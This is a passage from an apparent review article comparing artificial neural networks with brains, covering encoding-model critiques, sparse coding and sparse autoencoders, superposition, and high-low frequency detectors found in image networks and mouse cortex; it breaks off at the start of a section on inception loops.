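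GPT-style models, which read only from left to right, also lost their consistent advantage over models that use the words before and after each token. Some of that advantage came from taking activations only at the last token of a sentence. On the passages, left-to-right models did significantly better in 51.1% of comparisons with this method, but in fewer than 10% when the researchers averaged or summed the activations of all the tokens.

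### Sentence length and position

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove every simple explanation. Feghhi and colleagues also measured how much of GPT2-XL's success they could reproduce with features such as the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. Their measure was

share accounted for = 1 − (*R*² of both together − *R*² of simple features) / *R*² of language model

Suppose that the language model scores 0.04, the simple features score 0.03, and a regression with both scores 0.04. The language model adds 0.01 to the simple features, so they account for 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75%, of what it explains. The results for the passage dataset, with features added one after another, were:

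| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also fixed word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Word senses, which distinguish the animal "mouse" from the computer device, and sentence structure both depend on context. Together they added less than nine percentage points in either experiment. The variance being divided up is also small, since GPT2-XL alone explained less than 4% of the variance in the raw responses (*R*² = 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second).

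Length and position also explain why untrained transformers can predict brain activity. They accounted for 98.4% of what GPT2-XL with random weights explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. A random network carries information about length because the function in its feed-forward layers turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average above zero, so summing the activations of all the tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence. It also carries information about position, because GPT2 adds a different vector to the token at each position before the first block. The random network's success is therefore not evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

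Hadidi and colleagues found similar results on all three datasets. When a regression already included position, the number of words and, for the passages, fixed word vectors, adding trained GPT2-XL significantly improved predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes in the sentence data. It did not improve predictions for any brain region in the story data.

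But word position may also track comprehension, because in the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. The neighbour model is similarly ambiguous, because sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as being close together in time. These datasets can't separate the explanations, which is a reason to distrust the original conclusion but doesn't prove that the brain was responding only to position.

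### How far the criticism extends

On the page *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase replies in detail to an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper. Nastase agrees that shuffled splits undermine core results of the 2021 study, but warns against dismissing encoding models as a whole. Most of the studies Nastase checked had kept the training and test data separate in time or tested on new stories.

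Other groups have found that language models that predict the next word better also fit brain recordings better. Caucheteux and King found this using fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and Antonello and Huth found it using a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. Nastase adds that the 2021 study used only voxels chosen by a language localizer. A localizer favours voxels that respond strongly to any sentence, but an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ between sentences.

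Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published version of their criticism. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and list the localizer as a weakness. They also reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match between language models and fMRI persists after the number of dimensions is reduced, and is specific to models trained on human language. But *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that targets whose correspondence with the model had been destroyed still recovered 83–92% of an alignment score.

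Many studies besides the flawed one still support the claim that language models can predict brain responses to language. The evidence that the brain works by predicting the next word is much weaker. Even where models that predict text better also predict brain responses better, Antonello and Huth's explanation, that these models have probably also learned more useful features, fits the results equally well.

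### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can predict brain activity well even if many of the network's units have no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give those units weights close to zero. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore ran the regression in both directions, predicting neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex from a network's units and each unit from the neurons. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

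SciTechDaily reports that the stimuli were 1,320 natural photographs and realistic synthetic images of things such as bears, chairs and planes. Another 300 images showed the same objects in stylised forms such as outlines and drawings. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a related conference abstract, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques.

Networks with high forward scores explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but they often contained units that the neurons could not predict. The conference abstract reports this asymmetry in several designs, from AlexNet to a vision transformer. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the scores were similar in both directions, so the regression does not produce the asymmetry for every pair of systems.

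The abstract also describes 45 tasks in which the monkeys and 80 people told two kinds of object apart. The 10% of units that the neurons predicted best also predicted both species' performance better than the 10% they predicted worst, and this held across different categories of object.

Some of the asymmetry may still arise because researchers can read every unit in a network layer, while a few hundred recording sites cover only a tiny part of IT. A unit that seems unique to the network might match neurons that the electrodes missed. The comparison between monkeys doesn't entirely rule this out, because it uses only a small sample of neurons from each animal.

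Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry through training. They used an image network that learns without labels, and an older set of recordings from 168 sites. Their overall score, which Muzellec and Kar had introduced, combines forward predictivity *F* and reverse predictivity *R*:

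combined score = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

A large gap between *F* and *R* lowers this score. If *F* is 50% and *R* is 10%, the ordinary average is 30%, but the combined score is about 17%.

Kostousov and colleagues added a term to the training objective that concentrated the variation in the network's activations along fewer directions. Reverse predictivity rose from 12% to as much as 29%, and the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but under the combined score's formula, these rounded figures imply a fall from more than half of the variance to about a third. The network probably became easier to predict partly because its activations varied in fewer ways. A more balanced score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is a better model of the brain.

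### Brain-like attention heads

A network might also contain units that resemble the brain but contribute little to the network's answers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The study used EEG recordings from an earlier experiment in which people saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, in this case B. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples.

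For the human data, the researchers averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head during the 600 milliseconds after a person's eyes settled on an icon. This gave one waveform for each of the eight patterns. They then gave every attention head three scores:

- The brain score compares the head's similarity matrix for the eight patterns with the human one. It is a correlation between matrices, not an encoding model.
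- The patching score measures how much the head's output, copied from an intact prompt into a scrambled one, raises the probability of the correct answer. The top heads are called function vector heads and carry a compact summary of the task.
- The concept score measures whether the head represents a pattern in the same way across English words, German words and symbols.

Brain scores had almost no relation to patching scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. The researchers then ablated heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same number of random heads.

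| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Part of this difference comes from the selection method, because the patching score picks heads for their effect on the answer. Random heads are a fairer comparison, and the brain-like heads did matter somewhat more than those. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models.

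One group of brain-like attention heads contributed relatively little to accuracy. Of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B, nine attended mainly to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads and found heads with the same attention pattern in all 17 models. Novelty heads' attention also matched where people looked. But removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

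The match with people's gaze is ambiguous because most of it came from the five patterns, out of eight, in which the symbol that appears once is also the answer. People may have looked at that symbol for either reason.

The human data are also limited. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs, and the EEG signal may reflect attention, eye movements or the difficulty of a pattern as much as reasoning. A different recording method might pick out other heads. The ablations may also underestimate the importance of some heads, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. The study does not contradict the work of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who chose units by their response to language rather than by their resemblance to a brain signal. Those language units mattered to the models and matched the brain better than random units did.

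### What a prediction score can show

Some evidence suggests that the information that gives a language model a good brain score also helps its overall performance. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to match brain recordings poorly while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models whose match with the brain had been preserved. But the training may have removed information about language that brains and models both need, so the result is as consistent with brains and models using the same information as with their performing the same computation.

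A ranking of models can also be wrong even when the correct model is in it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements about which object in a set was the odd one out. They fitted each model to the human judgements, used it to generate artificial judgements, and then fitted all 20 models to the artificial ones. The model that had generated the data came first less than 80% of the time. The study used judgements rather than brain recordings, but most encoding models use a similarly flexible linear fit, so a small lead on a leaderboard such as Brain-Score is weak evidence that one model is more brain-like than another.

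Stricter tests use other brains as the standard. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the most restricted set of functions that can still accurately map one animal's responses onto another's. Only those functions may then be used to map a model onto a brain, or a brain onto a model. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether models reproduce the way a brain area relates to all the other areas. These relationships are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them.

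A high score is good evidence that a layer and a brain area carry some of the same information, if the test data are properly separate from the data used for fitting and if simple features and random networks score much lower. It doesn't show that the two systems compute this information in the same way, that the network uses the information, or that the rest of the network resembles the brain.

Experimenters can control neurons with a network that predicts the neurons' activity, without knowing whether the network and the brain process images by the same steps. Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial images that should strongly activate chosen sites in monkeys' V4, a middle stage of the visual system. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reports that the images raised activity 39% above the highest rate for natural images.

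## Sparse coding, from visual cortex to language models

With sparse coding, researchers search raw data, such as photographs, for a set of features that can describe each example using only a few at a time. Encoding models instead use features that a network learned for some other task. Neuroscientists used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and interpretability researchers now use it to split a language model's activations into features that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea that brains represent information sparsely to papers by Barlow in 1961 and Field in 1994.

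### Edge filters learned from photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to an edge at a particular position, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a preference for sparse descriptions could account for these responses. Their method treats a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns:

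patch ≈ *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + …

Each *φ* is a pattern of light and dark pixels that stays the same for every patch, and each *a* is the amount of that pattern in one particular patch. The method searches for the patterns and amounts that minimise

Σ (patch − reconstruction)² + *λ* Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ / *σ*)

The squared errors, added up over all the pixels, measure how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The rest is a sparsity penalty, where *λ* sets its weight and *σ* is a scaling constant. In one version, *S* is the absolute value. If *σ* is 1, the values of *S* add up to 1 for amounts of 1 and 0, but to 1.42 for amounts of 0.71 and 0.71, which have about the same sum of squares. The penalty is therefore lower for descriptions that use few patterns.

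Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. For each patch they solved for the best amount of each pattern, and after every 100 patches they adjusted the patterns slightly. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns looked like short edges, each confined to one part of the patch, with its own angle and width.

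The match with real simple cells was good but not exact. The model's filters responded to a range of scales averaging 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 in V1, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. The edges seem to come from the photographs, not the algorithm, because when Olshausen and Field applied the same procedure to artificial images made of scattered single pixels, it recovered single pixels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without favoring sparsity, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like the filters in V1.

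These results show that sparsity is enough to produce edge filters, but not that V1 learns them this way. Olshausen and Field wrote that a network could run their method using only local connections. Later modellers objected that the learning rule requires each synapse to have information about many other, often distant, neurons. The model also leaves out cells that respond most to one direction of movement and the more complicated responses of later visual areas.

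Other training objectives can produce similar filters. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes networks trained to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. They developed edge filters without a sparsity penalty, but their activations became sparse anyway, so sparsity may still be what the two results have in common.

### Neurons that respond to several things

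Edge filters are easy to describe, but most units deeper in a network or a brain are not. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that researchers in both neuroscience and interpretability began with single neurons and then found that many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic, and neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity when a neuron's response depends on several aspects of a task.

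Hu and colleagues cite Rigotti and colleagues (2013) as a warning against studying only selective neurons. Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects, chosen from a set of four, and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One neuron responded when object C came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task.

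To test whether the mixed responses carried information of their own, the researchers added noise that gave each neuron the same average response in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They could still decode the task from the whole population, although accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more to remember.

A neuron that responds to a combination of object and task makes some decisions much easier. Suppose a monkey had to press a lever for object C in the recognition task and for object A in the recall task, but not for the other two pairings. If one neuron signals the object and another signals the task, no threshold on a weighted sum of their activity can separate the pairings that require a press from those that don't. Adding a third neuron that fires only for C in the recognition task makes this separation possible.

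Rigotti and colleagues measured this advantage by estimating how many yes-or-no classifications of the 24 conditions a weighted sum could perform. If the population's activity has *d* dimensions, the number is about 2*ᵈ*. They estimated 24 dimensions for the recorded neurons, which allows every possible classification, or about 17 million. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions, and so fewer than 256 classifications. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of dimensions fell, even though the researchers could still decode which objects the monkeys had seen. This links mixed selectivity to performance only by correlation. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixed selectivity in either area, so it may be less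 common than the earlier result suggests.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units in artificial networks is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition differs from mixed selectivity. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, every neuron can help represent every input without there being more features than dimensions. The monkeys' 24 conditions were far fewer than the 237 neurons, and mixed selectivity gave the population more dimensions for later neurons to use rather than fitting many features into few dimensions. Both effects make single cells hard to interpret in similar ways, but this similarity is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

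### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. They gave each network a list of feature values, *x*, most of which were zero, and trained it to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then restore it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the compressed version, and each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. The constants *b* can shift the result before ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

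A network with two dimensions and five features kept the two most important features and ignored the rest when the features were often active together. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Three features are easier to work through by hand. The best arrangement in two dimensions is three arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, and cos 120° = −½. Reading out one feature therefore picks up −½ of each of the other two. With *b* set to zero, the results are:

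| Active features | Values before ReLU | Values after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its interference with the others is negative, and ReLU removes it completely. When two are active, each halves the other's value, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 5% of the cases where any is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that are usually inactive. Without ReLU, the interference would remain in the output, and the network would never do better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

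Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. But Elhage and colleagues built the sparse features into the data, so the experiments show that superposition can happen without measuring how much occurs in a language model. They suspected that the neat geometric arrangements were at least partly peculiar to the toy networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, listing its units will not reveal them. Elhage and colleagues suggested recovering the features with sparse coding, and cited Olshausen's early work among the classic methods. They noted that this reverses the usual view in neuroscience, where neurons produce a sparse code for their input. Interpretability researchers instead look for a sparse code hidden in the neurons' activity.

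The citations clearly show that interpretability researchers borrowed sparse coding from neuroscience, with engineering as an important intermediary. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. Engineers developed similar methods, called dictionary learning, to compress signals, and Arora and colleagues later applied the idea to word vectors. After Elhage's paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. In 2023, Bricken's team at the AI company Anthropic and a group led by Hoagy Cunningham used sparse autoencoders on real language models.

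Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version they used on a larger model. If *x* is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder computes the activation of each feature *i* and then rebuilds *x* from them:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The weights *e*ᵢ detect the feature, *d*ᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are learned constants. Training minimises

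‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. This is the same trade-off that Olshausen and Field used, with a model's activations in place of a photograph. The length of *d*ᵢ is in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the cost by making *f*ᵢ tiny and *d*ᵢ enormous.

The main practical difference is that a sparse autoencoder calculates the amounts in one step. Olshausen and Field solved for the best amounts separately for every patch, which would take far too long for a modern language model. The one-step calculation can be less accurate, as the triangle shows. If *e*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the three arrows and the constants are zero, the autoencoder recovers a single active feature perfectly but gives two active features half their true values. Solving for the best non-negative amounts would recover both almost completely.

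### Features found in language models

Anthropic's 2023 study, a chapter of Bricken's thesis, used a one-layer transformer. The researchers found features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they fixed the Arabic feature at a high value, the model produced Arabic text. Features from two training runs also matched each other much better than the models' own units did.

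Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages, and some responded to pictures even though the autoencoders had trained only on text. Changing features changed the model's output in ways that fitted their apparent meanings.

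To judge whether a feature is interpretable, researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly, propose a description and check how well it fits. In the 2023 study, people and an automated procedure both scored features and ordinary units. For features tied to particular tokens, such as Arabic script, the team could also calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the feature was active. That calculation doesn't work for a concept like sarcasm, so Templeton's team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate examples from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies it).

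A high rating means that the concept is usually present when the feature is active, but the feature may be inactive even when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues chose the features for this detailed test because they were easy to describe, so the ratings cannot be generalized to all 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

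### Features that split, change or go missing

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on how many it may use. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken's team found a single feature for base64. With 4,096, that feature split into three, one of which responded specifically to base64 that decodes into ordinary text characters. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, since a larger dictionary might describe the same thing in more detail.

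Feature absorption is harder to defend. Suppose one feature detects words beginning with S and another detects the word "short". Activating both for "short" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating only the specific feature and having it also encode the first letter. The penalty can therefore make the general feature stay inactive for "short", even though the word fits its description.

Changing only the random seed can also change the features an autoencoder learns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose on autoencoders that learned different features from the same data. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than some TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for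 each input. Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder to make features in vision models more stable.

Another reply is that the features may be unstable while the space they cover is stable. For example, two autoencoders can divide the same plane along different axes. Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found this pattern across separately trained autoencoders, and Leask and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. These results suggest that autoencoders pick up real structure in the activations, but that individual features should not be treated as the basic parts of the model.

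More data will not always show which features are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. If a model always processed thunder and lightning together, a single feature for storms would reconstruct its activations just as well as two. For similar reasons, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls an autoencoder's outputs "latents" and reserves "features" for what the model represents.

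Results on practical tasks have been mixed. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which one feature was more accurate than the official labels of a grammar test, but say that usually no small set of features matches the concept a researcher needs. The training data can be the cause. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat conversations had them. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This is a sensible defence, but it gives up one of the method's most attractive uses. If researchers already have labelled examples of deception, they can train a probe that can use any direction in the activations, not just those an autoencoder learned.

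The reconstructions also lose information that the model uses. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the missing information from the original activations, so it is not just noise. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a redesign, the gated sparse autoencoder, that improved reconstruction, but raters who didn't know which design had produced each feature found the two designs' features about equally interpretable.

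As with the dead salmon, researchers also need a way to estimate how many discoveries are false, especially since Heap and colleagues found plausible features in transformers with random weights. To limit the share of false discoveries, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a statistical method that compares real variables with deliberately useless imitations, called knockoffs.

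Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the model computes with them. Sharkey and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders decompose activations, not the mechanisms that produce them. When features overlap, the weights between them also contain accidental connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

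### Sparse autoencoders applied to brain data

Neuroscientists had their own reasons to use the method. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a sparse autoencoder for neural recordings that a Harvard team published in *Neuron* in March 2025. It grew out of several years of work on combining neural networks with explicit models of data, and Ba writes that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models only after the team's work. DUNL therefore looks more like a parallel development from shared roots than a borrowing from interpretability.

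DUNL separates overlapping responses within a single neuron. It treats the neuron's average activity at time *t* as

Σₖ Σₛ codeₖ(*s*) × kernelₖ(*t* − *s*)

Each kernel is the shape of one type of response, such as a brief burst, and its code gives the time and size of each occurrence. Most entries in the code are zero. The team used DUNL to separate dopamine neurons' responses into one part for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. They also used it to detect events in thalamic neurons during whisker stimulation and to find different response patterns to pulses of odour in the olfactory cortex. DUNL works on single neurons and single trials, unlike methods for finding trends across a population. A person still has to decide what each component means, and Ba asks whether the components are the true ones.

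*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) places a TopK autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. Any features the autoencoder finds are features of the transformer, so linking them to the mice's neurons takes further evidence.

Researchers have also brought the method back from language models to brain recordings. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) say interpretability research inspired their work, and they cite Cunningham's paper for the autoencoder. They used fMRI scans of eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs, and split the activity in each visual region into patterns across voxels without using information about the photographs. They compared sparse autoencoders with three older methods and with single voxels. Because 10,000 responses is a small training set, they then used an encoding model to predict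 each person's responses to about 120,000 more photographs and repeated the analysis.

To interpret a pattern, they took the 0.2% of photographs in which it was strongest and used an AI model's labels to check which of about 1,300 concepts the photographs had in common. The score was the share of these photographs that showed the concept, multiplied by up to two for rare concepts. They matched patterns to concepts using half of the data and calculated the scores from the other half. The table gives the average number of concepts per person for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5.

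| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |

The measured responses are safer evidence than the predicted ones, which may reflect the encoding model as much as the brain. On measured responses alone, the sparse autoencoder did much better than the other methods. It produces more patterns than most of them, which gives it more chances to match a concept, but single voxels also provide about 40,000 candidates per person and matched fewer than half as many concepts. However, a score above 0.5 is fairly easy to reach. A rare concept can score that high when only a quarter of the photographs show it, and 0.2% of 10,000 measured responses is just 20 photographs.

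Wasserman and colleagues checked their scoring against what neuroscientists already knew by applying it to the average activity of whole regions. The scoring matched the fusiform face area to people and faces, and it matched regions that respond to places to indoor and outdoor scenes. The researchers also measured how often the same concepts appeared in the same region across people. In a region that responds to bodies, 84% of concepts were consistent between pairs of people and 61% across all eight, compared with 73% and 42% in the fusiform face area. Consistency was significantly above a null baseline in only two of the nine regions for pairs of people, and in six across all eight people.

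Some of the patterns were more specific than the known roles of their regions. The body region had separate patterns for surfing, tennis and brushing teeth, and a region for places had separate ones for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. These are hypotheses about the brain, and Wasserman and colleagues say confirming them will take targeted experiments. Showing people waves without a surfer, for example, would test whether the surfing pattern depends on the sea.

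## High-low frequency detectors, found in networks and then in mice

The edge filters that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs resembled simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described decades earlier. High-low frequency detectors, however, were first found by interpretability researchers in an artificial image network. These units respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and neuroscientists later reported neurons in mice with a similar preference.

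### The circuits programme

The units were found in the circuits programme, in which Olah and colleagues studied a network as biologists study cells under a microscope. They spent thousands of hours on single units and connections, mostly in InceptionV1, and made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand; weights connect these features into circuits, whose algorithms researchers can read; and similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, which they called universality.

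Their clearest circuit detects curves. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler detectors with a similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors with the opposite orientation. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to match this description, the resulting circuit behaved much like the trained one.

If universality is true, researchers could catalogue visual features once, in a sort of periodic table, and expect to find them in new networks. Otherwise they would have to start afresh with each network. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They also warned that correlated activations don't prove that two networks share a feature, because a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. A convincing case needs to show the same feature in each network, built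 from the same parts by similar weights.

They also wondered whether brains might learn the same features. High-low frequency detectors were a better test of this than curve detectors, because nobody had predicted them. Neuroscientists already believed that animals have curve detectors, and anyone might have guessed that networks would too.

### Fine texture beside coarse texture

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Stripes that repeat every 2 degrees of the visual field have a frequency of 0.5 cycles per degree. Feathers have a high spatial frequency and a blurred background has a low one.

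Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe fifteen units in one early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their patch of the image has a high frequency and the other side a low one. The first piece of evidence comes from feature visualization, which creates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It starts with random noise and repeatedly applies

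new image = old image + step size × gradient

where the gradient measures how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose that a unit's activation is twice the first pixel minus the second. The gradient is then (2, −1), and a step size of 0.1 brightens the first pixel by 0.2 and darkens the second by 0.1, which raises the activation by 0.5. Every change to the noise is there because it increased the activation, so the method shows what causes the unit to respond and not just what tends to accompany its response.

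For all fifteen units, the resulting images had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. A unit might also respond to something unrelated that a single image would not show, so the researchers also made batches of images with an extra reward for differing from one another. Every image had the contrast in frequency.

Because artificial images may look like nothing the network normally receives, Schubert and colleagues also looked at the photographs that activated the units most. Many showed a detailed object in front of a blurred background, such as a microphone's metal mesh or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed two textures on one object, such as a music player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen, so the units detect changes in texture rather than object boundaries.

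The last test used tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that plots a neuron's response as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus. Schubert and colleagues generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all orientations.

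### How the detectors work

The researchers could also read the network's weights to work out how it builds these units. They used a form of matrix factorisation, which describes a large table of weights as a combination of a few simpler patterns. This separated the earlier units that feed the detectors into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse textures, both mostly regardless of orientation. All the detectors use the same two groups but differ in where they apply them.

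In a simplified detector, fine texture has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture has the opposite weights.

| Left side | Right side | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

The detector responds only to the change from fine to coarse, and rotating the arrangement of weights gives a detector for another direction. InceptionV1 passes information between these layers through a small number of units, which may have made the two groups look more distinct than they are. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

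The detectors seem to be most useful for finding the edges of objects. Eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to them in the next layer help detect boundaries. These boundary units also use ordinary edges and differences in colour, and they often respond in the same way whichever side has the finer texture. This account relies on the weights. Ablating the detectors and measuring how much worse the boundary units perform would be a more direct test.

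Similar detectors turned up in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Schubert and colleagues also examined the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the residual network, and found that the detectors were built from fine and coarse parts in the same way. This supports universality much better than correlated activations would. But they identified only a few candidate detectors in the most different network, an AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of objects. All the networks also learned from photographs, and camera lenses often blur the background. Animals offer a more independent test because their visual systems don't develop by looking at photographs.

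### Digital twins and inception loops

Feature visualization needs a gradient, which nobody can calculate for a living neuron. In 2019, Walker and colleagues introduced a workaround called an inception loop. Researchers train a network to predict the recorded neurons' responses, run feature visualization on this "digital twin", and then test the resulting images on the animal. Bashivan's team used a similar approach to drive neurons in monkeys.

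Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used the loop to study V1:

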